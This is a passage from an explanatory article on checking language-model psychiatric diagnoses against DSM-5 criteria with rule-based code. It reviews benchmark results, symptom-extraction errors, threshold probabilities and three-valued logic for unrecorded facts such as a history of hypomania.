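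- Describe the required inputs in plain language, including how to obtain them and why they matter.
- Explain the general approach behind the recommendations, which can include the logic, along with the data and the validation results.
- Show relevant facts about the patient, and point out missing or unexpected inputs.

The agency does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

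A DSM-5 program could follow these recommendations fairly easily. Its inputs are findings, its logic is the published criteria, and it could list every condition it has no finding for. For the constructed patient, that list would include past hypomania. The guidance doesn't rule out a model judge either. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall, an official says software based on a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. The agency has no specific recommendations on what usability testing would demonstrate this. Its presenters also warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or overlook something the software omitted.

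To be exempt, software that allows independent review must also meet the other three criteria. Software that gives one specific diagnosis fails one of these, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the rest of the criteria. Software that gives its recommendations to patients instead of professionals still counts as a device.

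## Which diagnostic errors can rules catch?

A program can catch an error in a reasoning trace only if the criteria cover it. The table lists six errors that a program detects with certainty if it has the right findings, each with an invented one-line trace. The examples assume that every patient is impaired and that nothing unmentioned rules out MDD.

| Error | Trace | What the program finds |
|---|---|---|
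| Too few symptoms | "Low mood, insomnia, fatigue and guilt for three weeks, so MDD." | Four symptoms, but MDD requires five |
| No core symptom | "Insomnia, fatigue, guilt, weight loss and poor concentration for a month, so MDD." | Five symptoms, but neither depressed mood nor loss of interest |
| Too short a duration | "Low mood, no interest, insomnia, fatigue and guilt for ten days, so MDD." | Ten days, but MDD requires 14 |
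| Recorded exclusion ignored | "Low mood, no interest, insomnia, fatigue and guilt for a month, and mania in 2019, so MDD." | A past manic episode, which rules out MDD |
| Incompatible diagnoses | "She has MDD and bipolar II disorder." | Bipolar II requires a past hypomanic episode, and MDD requires that there was none |
| Wrong count | "She has six symptoms: low mood, insomnia, fatigue, guilt and poor concentration." | The trace lists five symptoms |

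A program can detect incompatible diagnoses and wrong counts from the reasoning trace alone, because both are contradictions within the trace. It still needs the patient's findings to decide which of two incompatible diagnoses to drop. Whoever writes the rules also has to know which diagnoses conflict. Major depressive disorder and persistent depressive disorder, for example, can be diagnosed together.

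A miscount does not always change the diagnosis. The patient in the last row still has enough symptoms for MDD. But a trace that reaches five symptoms by counting agitation and slowing separately has only four, too few for the diagnosis. A useful program would therefore report both the miscount and whether the diagnosis still follows.

A rule check for major depressive disorder should also name the criterion that failed, because a clinician would respond differently to each failure. A patient with ten days of symptoms may meet the criteria by the end of the week. A patient with four symptoms may have a fifth that nobody asked about, and a patient with past mania probably needs a different diagnosis.

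The core-symptom rule probably catches few errors that the symptom count misses. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had language models answer the eight-question depression questionnaire as simulated patients. Of the 9,590 simulated patients who scored at least 10, the usual threshold for moderate depression, only 257 (2.7%) had neither core symptom on more than half the days. If the models had combined their usual answers at random, the figure would have been 10.4%. The rate varied eighteen-fold between models, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026), models marked depressive symptoms in social media posts, and every post in which they marked at least five symptoms included a core one. Neither study asked models to diagnose patients, but both suggest that models rarely describe depression without a core symptom.

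### Cases generated from the rules

*MENTALBENCH* tests the choice between similar disorders on a much larger scale. Its 24,750 cases come from MentalKG, the knowledge graph described above. For each case, the researchers took a set of symptoms from the graph and added details such as the patient's age and occupation. A language model then turned these into a 150- to 200-word description. The model under test reads the description and picks from four diagnoses.

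| Type of case | Number | Content of the description | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chart | 1,725 | Everything that one disorder requires, in clinical language | One diagnosis |
| Patient self-report | 3,450 | The main features of one disorder, usually with too few symptoms, in everyday language | One diagnosis |
| Ambiguous | 6,525 | A similar self-report, with an added feature that suggests a second disorder | Both diagnoses |
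| Unambiguous | 13,050 | The same, with further facts that decide between the two disorders | One diagnosis |

An ambiguous case might describe a depressed patient with some manic symptoms. The unambiguous version would also state whether the patient has ever had a manic episode. A manic episode points to bipolar I disorder, while symptoms that fall short of one, in a patient who has never had one, point to MDD.

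The table below shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 22 models. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every correct diagnosis and no others. Anyone can download the open models, whereas the closed ones are available only through a company's service.

| Model and release date | Chart | Self-report | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | |
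| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 35.2 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 15.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 22.5 | 70.3 |
| **Open** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B, July 2024 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 39.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B, April 2025 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B, April 2025 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 28.6 |

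Most models did well on charts, so they seem to know what a typical case of each disorder looks like. On the other two-disorder cases, open models averaged about 23 points lower when the case was unambiguous than when it was ambiguous, while closed models averaged about 40 points lower when it was ambiguous.

These gaps mostly reflect how many diagnoses each model gave. On unambiguous cases, Qwen 3 235B included the correct diagnosis 96% of the time, but only 57% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. It often named the right disorder but failed to rule out the other one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave one diagnosis, so it did poorly on the ambiguous cases.

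On the unambiguous cases, the models did well when the prompt required a single answer and much worse when it allowed several. *MENTALBENCH* concludes that the models have the clinical knowledge but can't work out how many diagnoses the evidence supports. That is plausible, although the single-answer prompt also makes the task easier, since a model only has to decide which diagnosis fits best.

A rule check could help with some of these surplus diagnoses. If a model answers "MDD and bipolar I disorder", a program can reject the pair and use the patient's history to decide between them, without being told how many diagnoses to expect.

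### What the benchmark leaves untested

The scores on ambiguous cases are poor evidence of bad reasoning. *MENTALBENCH* requires both diagnoses when the description doesn't establish which one is right, but the question in its prompt is whether one diagnosis or several "are correct". A patient cannot have both MDD and bipolar I disorder, so a model has good reason to choose only one, which the benchmark marks wrong. A rule check would reject the answer that the benchmark counts as right. It would be fairer to allow the answer that more information is needed.

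The benchmark also can't show whether models notice that a patient has too few symptoms. One published example is the case with four depressive symptoms over five months: depressed mood, agitation or slowing, worthlessness or guilt, and thoughts of death. The expected answer for the unambiguous version of this case is MDD, but the Python program above would reject that diagnosis.

The missing symptoms are left out deliberately, because patients often describe only their main complaints. But 23,025 cases, or 93% of the total, start from these reduced symptom lists. The rest are charts, which can't test the symptom count either, because each one describes a patient who meets the criteria. A better test would include charts that list four symptoms, state that the other five are absent, and offer "none of these" as an answer.

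Models also had trouble identifying persistent depressive disorder. *MENTALBENCH* attributes this to confusion with MDD over how long symptoms must last (two years for persistent depressive disorder, two weeks for MDD). The explanation is reasonable, but the benchmark required models to answer with letters only, so there are no reasoning traces to confirm it.

If a trace diagnoses persistent depressive disorder after five months of symptoms, the program catches the mistake because the duration test fails. If a trace diagnoses only major depressive disorder (MDD) in someone who has been depressed for three years, the program can miss the mistake, because MDD has no maximum duration and its rule may still pass. To find the missing diagnosis, the program also has to run the rule for persistent depressive disorder. It should therefore run every rule it has, not only the rule for the diagnosis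 in the trace.

The newest models in the published results are about a year old, so current ones would probably score higher. *MENTALBENCH* also gives each model a finished description, whereas Shin and colleagues use the same graph to test whether models can get the facts by interviewing a patient.

### Rules that guide a model

Expert rules can also improve a diagnosis while a model is still working on it. Two studies by the same team at the University of California, San Francisco, tried this on teaching cases from the DSM-5-TR casebook. They report sensitivity, the share of the correct diagnoses that the model finds, and positive predictive value, the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct.

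In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (2026; preprint 2025), Sarma, Hanss and colleagues turned the decision trees in a DSM-5-TR handbook into yes-or-no questions for a model to answer about each case. The trees are branching sequences of questions that help a clinician rule disorders in or out. The model's answers determined which branch to follow and which diagnosis to give.

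GPT-4o was the best of the three models when asked for diagnoses directly:

| Method | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76.7% | 40.4% |
| Decision trees | 70.9% | 65.3% |

GPT-4o gave about three wrong diagnoses for every two right ones when asked directly, and about one wrong diagnosis for every two right ones when it used the trees. The trees raised the positive predictive value in all six of the study's comparisons but significantly lowered sensitivity in four. A wrong answer early in a tree can lead away from the correct diagnosis.

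The questions also needed several rounds of rewording. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that the models confused substance use with the side effects of medicines and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts experienced as alien or unwanted. The team used some of its 93 cases to improve the wording and kept the others for the final test. GPT-4o and the two older GPT models in the study are well behind current models, which would probably need less help with vocabulary.

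In their later study of 106 cases, Sarma and colleagues compared two other ways of improving diagnoses. One was simulated reasoning, the intermediate text that some models generate before they answer. The other was self-verification, the extra round of prompts in which a model compared its diagnoses in pairs. Self-verification could remove diagnoses but not add any.

The table gives sensitivity followed by positive predictive value. The last two columns come from the study's counts of right and wrong diagnoses before and after self-verification.

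| Model | Simulated reasoning | One prompt | With self-verification | Wrong diagnoses removed | Right diagnoses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 77%, 53% | 75%, 63% | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 75%, 57% | 73%, 64% | 36 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 79%, 63% | 77%, 67% | 19 | 6 |
| o3-pro | Yes | 82%, 76% | 78%, 78% | 8 | 9 |

Both methods significantly raised the positive predictive value, and neither significantly affected sensitivity. But self-verification helped the weaker models far more than it helped o3-pro, where it removed nine right diagnoses and eight wrong ones. On these counts, o3-pro was at least as good without self-verification, although the study ranks o3-pro with self-verification best. When a model makes fewer mistakes, a filter has fewer wrong diagnoses to remove and more right ones it could remove by mistake.

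The self-verification prompt may explain some of this. As published, it names the two diagnoses but doesn't include the patient's case, and each prompt ran without earlier context. If the researchers used it in this form, the model had to decide from the names alone which disorder usually explains the other. This may work for common pairs, but it can't account for the patient's history.

One of the 106 cases had no diagnosis, but every model gave it at least one. A program that ran all its rules could return no diagnoses for such a patient.

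The decision trees guided a model towards a diagnosis, and self-verification asked a model to reconsider its own list, so neither study checked a diagnosis from outside the model. The studies suggest that models often give surplus diagnoses and that expert rules can reduce them, but they don't show how many errors a rule check would find. The cases were also easier than real ones because they were teaching cases and included more information than a clinician usually has. Sarma told Dolan that he would expect much worse performance with real patients.

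### How many real errors would a check correct?

No published study appears to have measured how often an external DSM-5 rule check corrects diagnostic errors in real patients. The closest evidence in psychiatry concerns the kinds of errors that models make. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 712 real psychiatric records, which psychiatrists had labelled according to ICD-11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It chose the right broad category, such as mood disorders, for 81% of patients, but the right disorder for only 60%, and for 40% of those with mood disorders.

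Twelve psychiatrists then reviewed 360 wrong answers, 20 from each model. They classified 25% as wrong inference, meaning the model worked from the right symptoms but drew the wrong conclusion. They classified another 22% as identification failures and 21% as omitted symptoms. Typing errors and refusals to answer made up 11%.

Rule checks are designed to find wrong inferences, so a quarter is a reasonable first guess at the share of errors they can catch. The true share could be higher, because a trace that omits a symptom may be left with too few symptoms for its diagnosis and fail the check. It could also be lower, because some wrong inferences involve clinical judgement that no rule covers. The sample gave weak models as much weight as strong ones, and the study left out patients with more than one disorder or an unclear diagnosis, so the mix of errors may be quite different in current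 models and ordinary clinics.

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 400 wrong, about the error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that study. A rule check that catches a quarter of the errors would flag 100 and miss 300. If it also rejected 10% of the 600 correct diagnoses because of wrongly extracted findings, it would add 60 false alarms, and more than a third of its 160 warnings would be mistaken. Accuracy would rise from 60% to 70% only if clinicians corrected all 100 flagged errors and ignored all 60 false alarms.

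Outside psychiatry, *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of a check. Cao and Chen built profiles of many lung diseases. Each profile lists the evidence the disease requires, the findings that count against it, similar diseases and the tests a doctor should order. Their system compares a model's reasoning with these profiles and labels each requirement satisfied, unresolved or violated. It can then make limited changes, such as adding a missing test or removing a diagnosis that the evidence clearly contradicts.

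On 188 real cases, GPT-5.5's final diagnoses scored 0.71 out of 1 for precision with the full system and 0.62 without the profiles. Profiles that specialists wrote by hand raised the score only slightly more, to 0.72. The profiles had a larger effect on how well the model revised its list of possible diagnoses when new evidence arrived, raising that score from 0.36 to 0.68.

This is encouraging for the general idea, but VeriDx uses language models both to extract the claims and to judge whether the reasoning meets the requirements. A DSM-5 rule check would leave that judgment to separate code, and the result doesn't show what such code would achieve. Cao and Chen also tested the system only on lung disease, where scans and laboratory tests can often settle a question, unlike in psychiatry.

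A direct study in psychiatry would need real patients, reference diagnoses from clinicians who hadn't seen the model's answer, and the model's reasoning trace for each case. Researchers could then count how many wrong diagnoses the rules flag, how many they miss, and how many correct diagnoses they reject. The study would also have to record what clinicians do after a warning, because flagging an error helps the patient only if someone corrects it.

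## What happens when the symptoms given to the rules are wrong?

Judging by the psychiatrists' review of wrong diagnoses described above, models seem to make more mistakes identifying symptoms than reasoning from them. A rule check cannot correct a misread symptom because the findings are its only input.

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that for three weeks she has felt low, slept badly, been tired all day and struggled to concentrate. She has missed work, and her sister blames herself for all of it. The woman has four symptoms of MDD, one fewer than the diagnosis requires. A model then writes: "Low mood, insomnia, fatigue, poor concentration and excessive guilt for three weeks, with missed work. No exclusion applies, so MDD."

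The guilt is the sister's, but the trace now lists the same findings as the constructed patient's notes, so the Python program returns the same result, MDD. A solver that tests each step would also pass the trace, because the conclusion follows from the findings.

### Ways to misread an interview

The examples below are invented. Each one produces a finding that a program would accept.

| Error | What the patient says or does | Wrong finding |
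|---|---|---|
| Missed negation | "I wouldn't say I've lost interest in things." | Loss of interest: present |
| Someone else's symptom | "My brother was manic last year." | Past mania: present |
| Past taken for present | "I hardly slept the winter my son was born." | Insomnia: present |
| Grief read as a symptom | "I cry when I see his coat, but most days I'm all right." | Depressed mood: present, every day |
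| Side effect read as a symptom | "These allergy tablets knock me out." | Fatigue: present, no cause recorded |
| Figurative speech | "I nearly died of embarrassment." | Thoughts of death: present |
| Sign that nobody mentions | She paces the room throughout the interview. | Agitation: absent |

Attributing the brother's mania to the patient would remove a correct diagnosis of MDD. Misreading the idiom about embarrassment as a thought of death would be enough to add an item to the Python program's count, because thoughts of death do not have to occur nearly every day.

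Discarding everything in the past tense would prevent the insomnia error, but it would also discard a patient's own past mania. The extractor therefore has to date each fact and record whose it is. The `source` field in the Python program records who reported a symptom, not who has it.

Standard phrases in hospital notes are fairly easy to classify. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested a classifier that looks for wording such as "family history of". The classifier reached F1 scores of 0.97 for negation, 0.97 for past conditions and 0.90 for family history, although the last figure is based on only ten mentions. More than half of its errors came from hedged wording, where it labelled "likely" conditions as uncertain but physicians read them as present.

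Symptoms are harder to extract from less direct language. *MedError* sorted 1,187 extraction errors from clinical notes into 25 classes, and the most common errors involved facts that the text only implied, followed by negation and exclusion. Mental health notes contain a lot of indirect and negated language, according to *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*. Such language may partly explain why most models in *MENTALBENCH* did somewhat worse on self-reports than on charts.

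An error can also arise after a model has read the text correctly, when software converts the patient's words into standard terms. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) reports 26 cases in which a symptom the patient had denied became a positive finding. Denied pain became "pain insensitivity", for example, because the software matched phrases by similarity of meaning. In another case, a small language model listed seven symptoms as absent, but the text had not explicitly denied six of them. The correct diagnosis, sarcoidosis, came last in the rule-based ranking, then rose to first after a researcher deleted the six false denials and added a finding the model had missed.

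Strong models probably misread symptoms more often than they invent them. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, reviewers examined 83 findings that GPT-5.2 reported but the reference labels lacked. They judged 45 likely to be valid and found none that were clearly invented. The rest included missed negations, past problems mistaken for current ones, and conditions inferred from a medicine. Inferring a condition from a medicine would be risky in psychiatry, because doctors prescribe antidepressants for anxiety and pain as well as depression.

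In a conversation, a short answer such as "Not really" can't be interpreted without the question before it, so Shin and colleagues give their extraction model both. They also give it a hint about which symptom the simulated patient was describing. Real interviews don't provide this hint, so extraction may be less accurate with real patients than in their simulation.

### Small errors near the threshold

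Suppose an extractor finds each present symptom with probability 0.90, wrongly reports each absent one with probability 0.05, and makes its errors independently. For a patient with exactly five of the nine symptoms, 92% of the findings will be right on average. She can reach the required count of five in these ways:

| Real symptoms found | Probability | False symptoms needed | Probability | Product |
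|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | None | 1 | 0.590 |
| 4 of 5 | 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328 | At least 1 of 4 | 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185 | 0.061 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.073 | At least 2 of 4 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.652** |

She therefore has about a 65% chance of reaching the count. About six of those percentage points come from cases where a false symptom replaces a real one that the extractor missed.

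A patient with four symptoms reaches the five-symptom threshold only if the extractor reports at least one symptom the patient doesn't have. The chance that it finds all four and adds one or more is 0.9⁴ × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 0.148. The chance that it finds three and adds at least two is another 0.007, so the total is about 16%. Extraction errors are less likely to change the result for patients further from the threshold. The chance of reaching it is 2% with three real symptoms, 90% with six and 98% with seven.

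This calculation ignores the core-symptom rule. If one of the five symptoms is a core symptom, adding the rule lowers the 65% only to 64%. The rule matters more for a patient who has four symptoms, none of them core. Her chance of passing falls from 16% to 7%, because at least one core symptom has to be falsely reported.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. For instance, a patient may play down every symptom. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) also raises the possibility that models discount symptoms when a patient seems to be coping well, which could remove several findings at once.

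As an extreme case, suppose the extractor either finds all of a patient's real symptoms or misses them all, and reports either all of the absent symptoms or none, with the same error rates as before. The patient with five symptoms now passes 90% of the time, and the patient with four passes 5% of the time. But the patient with seven passes only 90% of the time, down from 98%. Clustered errors therefore cause fewer wrong results near the threshold but more for patients who are clearly ill.

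Errors can also run in the same direction across patients. *ADAPTS* (2026) had models re-rate interviews about depression and anxiety. The models ranked patients by severity much as experts did, but their scores were consistently off. Adding explicit clinical conventions to the prompt improved their agreement with experts. In the example above, a more lenient extractor with a false-report rate of 0.15 would let the patient with four symptoms pass 41% of the time, and testing more patients would not average this error out.

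### Measured against clinicians

The most detailed comparison with clinicians uses the AMDP system, a list of 100 psychiatric symptoms and signs that is common in German-speaking countries. For *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) filmed three interviews in which a trained actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia. Ten models used the transcripts to rate each item as absent, present or not assessable, and 108 clinicians, most still in training, did the same from the videos. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings, taking about three hours per video.

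GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, each with 72% of ratings correct, while the clinicians averaged 68%. The last column leaves out nine items that depend on observation, such as blunted affect (reduced emotional expression) and restless movement.

| Interview | Average clinician | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 without observed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 81% | 85% |
| Mania | 68% | 76% | 81% |
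| Schizophrenia | 58% | 60% | 66% |

None of the differences between GPT-5.1 and the clinicians was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lenz and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 for this comparison because it had done best on the same interviews, and choosing it this way inflates its score.

The nine observed signs were the weakest area. GPT-5.1 rated them not assessable in 63% of cases, which is reasonable when only a transcript is available. In the schizophrenia interview, it got all nine wrong. Across all 300 ratings, it reported 19 symptoms as present that the panel had not, and missed 14 that the panel had reported. The clinicians' most common answers included 30 false reports but only eight misses.

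For depression in real patients, the best evidence comes from Kebe, Girard and colleagues, in *LLAMADRS*. They tested 25 open models on 541 recorded interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. A trained rater had scored each interview on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which grades ten symptoms from 0 to 6. The most accurate model, Qwen 2.5 72B, was off by an average of 0.74 points per symptom:

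| Symptom | Average error of Qwen 2.5 72B, in points |
|---|---|
| Reduced appetite | 0.50 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.58 |
| Reported sadness | 0.77 |
| Inability to feel | 0.89 |
| Reduced sleep | 0.92 |
| Apparent sadness | 0.94 |

One sadness item concerns what the patient says, and the other, apparent sadness, concerns how she looks. Across all the models, apparent sadness and inability to feel were the hardest items. Even an error of less than one point can matter, because DSM-5 requires a yes or a no. If a program counted a symptom as present at a score of 3 or more, a one-point error could change the answer.

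Kebe and colleagues also found that models did better when they rated each symptom separately and a program added up the scores. For Qwen 2.5 72B, this reduced the average error in the total from 5.5 points to 3.8 on a scale of 0 to 60. The result supports using a model to judge individual symptoms and ordinary code to count them.

*Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (Li, Barata and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the DSM-5 criteria. It used sentences from Reddit posts. Annotators had linked each sentence to one of the nine depressive symptoms and marked the symptom as present or absent. For example, "I'm already happy with who I am" concerns worthlessness but does not express it. A small model picked the symptom, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then checked whether the sentence expressed it.

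The small model picked the right symptom for 93% of the 324 test sentences. Deciding whether the symptom was present was much harder. In a typical run, the DeepSeek model wrongly rejected 20 of the 244 present symptoms and wrongly accepted 51 of the 80 absent ones. Its average accuracy was 78%, compared with 75% for a program that always answers "present".

These sentences were near misses, so the 64% false acceptance rate cannot replace the 5% in the calculation above. The prompt also encouraged leniency by allowing brief, mild or implied expressions to count. The model was small by current standards, so a frontier model would probably do better.

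Of the nine symptoms, the full system scored lowest on agitation or slowing, with an F1 score of 0.36 compared with 0.94 for suicidal thoughts, although only six test sentences contained the symptom. The definition in the prompt also included "restlessness" without the manual's requirement that other people can observe it.

All three studies point to trouble with signs that a clinician has to see, so a single accuracy figure for all nine symptoms can mislead. If slowing is one of the five symptoms of the patient in the calculation and nothing in the transcript reveals it, her chance of reaching the required count falls from 65% to 13%. A model may still miss such signs when it conducts the interview itself. In the simulated interviews of *MentalHospital* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 85 out of 100 for covering the main complaint but 56 for mental status, the part of an assessment that includes appearance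 and behaviour.

Giving the models symptom definitions may not help much either. Their average accuracy was 63% without the AMDP definitions and 61% with them, although the two best models improved slightly. In Li and colleagues' study, adding a definition without a further self-check made the model slightly worse at rejecting absent symptoms, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Requiring a quotation

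One remedy is to make the model quote the patient's words for every finding. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the transcript and is attributed to the patient. This stops the model from inventing a symptom out of nothing.

Requiring a quotation for each symptom would not have stopped the error about the sister, because the patient did say "blames herself for all of it" and the model could quote it. A quotation can also leave out words that change its meaning, such as the "I wouldn't say" that came before "I've lost interest". Missed symptoms and observed signs have no quotation to check.

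Models are also poor at choosing the right passage. In *AnchorSIPS*, Oliveira, Fong and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a psychosis-risk assessment form from 200 synthetic interviews and cite the lines that supported each answer. The best F1 score for these citations was 0.29. The score is low partly because the answer key lists only the patient's reply, so a model that also cites the interviewer's question loses points. But even by a measure that ignores extra citations, GPT-5.5 found only 63% of the supporting lines.

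GPT-5.5's final diagnoses were consistent with its own intermediate answers in 94.5% of these interviews, but only 17.8% of its answers were both correct and backed by a matching citation. The second figure is probably too low, because answers had to match the answer key exactly and many of them are free text. Still, a rule check would test only consistency, on which the model did very well.

### Extracting twice

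Comparing two independent extractions can reveal errors where they disagree. With the error rates used above, a single extraction contains at least one error for 52% of patients with five symptoms, while two independent extractions make the same error for only 6% of them. However, the two extractions disagree on at least one symptom for 75% of these patients, and somebody has to settle each disagreement.

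If both extractors always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the 52% doesn't change. Running one model several times comes close to this case. When Lenz and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on the AMDP items, it scored 72% with a majority vote over three runs and 73% at a setting meant to remove randomness. Using two different models should help more, but models from different companies also share many errors.

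A model and a person make a better pair than two people because their errors differ more. Pairs of clinicians in the AMDP study disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. Lenz and colleagues simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle these disagreements, and its choices were correct 69% of the time for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. Picking one of the two clinicians' answers at random was correct 41% to 46% of the time.

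### Asking a clinician to confirm

A clinician who has met the patient can add the pacing that the transcript left out and ask whose guilt it was. But clinicians also make mistakes. On 30 of the 300 AMDP ratings, both GPT-5.1 and more than 70% of the clinicians were wrong. Clinicians also tended to report symptoms that the panel did not, which makes them likely to approve a false symptom.

Explanations may help readers notice symptoms the model wrongly reports more than symptoms it misses. A psychiatrist on Li's team rated how well 32 of the model's explanations agreed with DSM-5, without knowing which of its decisions were correct. The explanations averaged 3.5 out of 5 when the model correctly called a symptom present and 1.9 when it wrongly did so. When it called a symptom absent, the averages were much closer, at 3.6 for correct decisions and 3.0 for wrong ones. Each average covers only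 eight explanations.

The form that the clinician confirms should therefore list all nine symptoms, including those marked absent. If it lists only the symptoms marked present, nothing prompts her to consider the others. Even a full list cannot supply information that nobody asked about.

A program can also show the clinician which findings matter most by reversing each one in turn and rerunning the rules. If a patient has exactly five symptoms, reversing any of them changes the result, so the clinician should confirm all five. If a patient has seven, including both core symptoms, reversing any single symptom doesn't change the result. Because the test reverses only one finding at a time, it will miss a cluster of errors, such as three symptoms that the model took from a description of the patient's sister.

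## What happens when the needed information was never collected?

The constructed patient's notes contain nothing about mania or hypomania because nobody asked her about them. The Python program therefore treats "never manic or hypomanic" as true and returns MDD, although her six days of elation point to bipolar II disorder. Every finding in her notes is correct, so better extraction wouldn't help.

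The program makes the closed-world assumption, treating every unrecorded fact as false. The Datalog rule above does the same, since `!HighEpisode(p, _)` is true whenever the engine cannot derive a high episode. The assumption is sensible when a record is complete by design, such as a timetable, where an unlisted train does not run. In interview notes, however, a blank may mean that the patient said no, that the clinician never asked, or that nobody wrote down the answer.

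Treating unrecorded information as absent makes MDD harder to diagnose when the information is a symptom, and easier when it is an exclusion such as a history of mania. A model could therefore pass the check every time even if its questions covered the nine depressive symptoms, their duration and impairment but left out mania.

Some health software works this way too. Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a language from the standards organization HL7 for writing medical rules, has a special value, `null`, for unknown facts, according to *Clinical Quality Language Release 1*. But when a criterion comes out as `null`, the software treats it as false, according to the guidance on health records in HL7's *Using CQL with FHIR*.

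The wording of an exclusion can then decide the diagnosis. If the field for past hypomania is empty, the test "past hypomania = false" gives `null`, and the patient doesn't qualify for MDD. The test "past hypomania is not true" gives true, and the patient qualifies. HL7 recommends the second form for yes-or-no fields. Its example is a "do not give this" flag on a medication order, where a blank normally means no. The second form is unsuitable for past hypomania because clinicians often forget to ask about it, so a blank may not mean no.

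### Why a missed hypomanic episode matters

Niktabe and Massoubre (2026) write in *Distinguishing bipolar disorder from unipolar depression in general practice* that doctors usually treat depression with antidepressants, while bipolar disorder requires long-term treatment with mood stabilisers. An antidepressant may trigger mania in someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, or make episodes more frequent. Reaching the right diagnosis often takes more than ten years. Doctors should screen patients for a personal or family history of bipolar disorder, mania or hypomania before prescribing sertraline, a common antidepressant, according to its US label (NDCList, *Sertraline Tablet, Film Coated*).

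The danger is less clear for bipolar II disorder. *Systematic Review of Second-Generation Antidepressant Monotherapy for Acute Bipolar-II Depression* (Elmosalamy, Keeth and colleagues, 2025) found six randomized trials of antidepressants without a mood stabiliser. Between 60% and 73% of patients improved on venlafaxine or sertraline. At most 20% switched into an abnormally raised mood, and the risk was no higher than with lithium in direct comparisons. The trials were few and short. *Neurobiology of Treatment-Emergent Mania Associated with Antidepressant* reports that guidelines still advise against an antidepressant alone for long-term treatment.

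A short course of sertraline might therefore do the constructed patient no harm. But her notes could also be missing a manic episode, which would mean she has bipolar I disorder. *Antidepressants in bipolar depression* reports that people with bipolar I switch about twice as often as people with bipolar II, and that 45% of their switches are into full mania, compared with about 10% in bipolar II.

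Such histories are common among patients treated for depression. Singh, Scouller and Smith (2017), in *Evaluation of the 13-item Hypomania Checklist*, assessed 149 primary-care patients with a recorded diagnosis of depression and long or repeated antidepressant treatment, and 24 of them (16%) met the criteria for bipolar disorder. Strawbridge, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Is there a ‘bipolar iceberg’ in UK primary care psychological therapy services?*, gave a structured interview to 368 patients of a London therapy service for depression and anxiety. They found that 20% met the criteria for bipolar II and 10% for bipolar I, but warned that they may have overestimated these rates.

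If the 16% figure held for 1,000 patients who met every other condition for MDD and whose records didn't mention mania, a closed-world program would pass all 1,000 and be wrong about 160 of them.

### Three values instead of two

The solution is to give each fact one of three values: true, false or unknown. The table shows how to combine them. Pairs without an unknown value combine as they do in ordinary true/false logic, and negating an unknown value gives unknown.

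| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A combination of criteria is true or false only if the missing fact could not change the result. The same principle applies when a rule requires five of nine symptoms. A patient with five confirmed symptoms meets the requirement whatever the other four turn out to be. A patient with three confirmed, one unknown and five denied cannot meet it. If four are confirmed and two are unknown, whether the patient meets it is undetermined.

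In Python, `None` can represent "unknown". The simplified checker below takes one answer per item and assumes that all the symptom answers concern the same two weeks:

```python
def negate(x):
    return None if x is None else not x

def all_of(values):
    if False in values:
        return False
    return None if None in values else True

def at_least(n, answers):
    if answers.count(True) >= n:
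        return True
    possible = len(answers) - answers.count(False)
    return None if possible >= n else False

def check_mdd(a):
    conditions = {
        "five symptoms":            at_least(5, [a[i] for i in DEPRESSIVE]),
        "core symptom":             at_least(1, [a["mood"], a["interest"]]),
        "distress or impairment":   a["impairment"],
        "no substance or illness":  negate(a["other cause"]),
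        "no psychotic explanation": negate(a["psychotic"]),
        "no past high episode":     negate(a["high episode"]),
    }
    result = all_of(list(conditions.values()))
    if result is None:
        return "undetermined", [c for c, v in conditions.items() if v is None]
    return ("met" if result else "not met"), []
```

When the result is undetermined, the checker also returns the conditions that somebody still has to ask about. The last column below assumes that the clinician asks the constructed patient about all three of her open conditions, and that the patient reports the six days, including raised energy.

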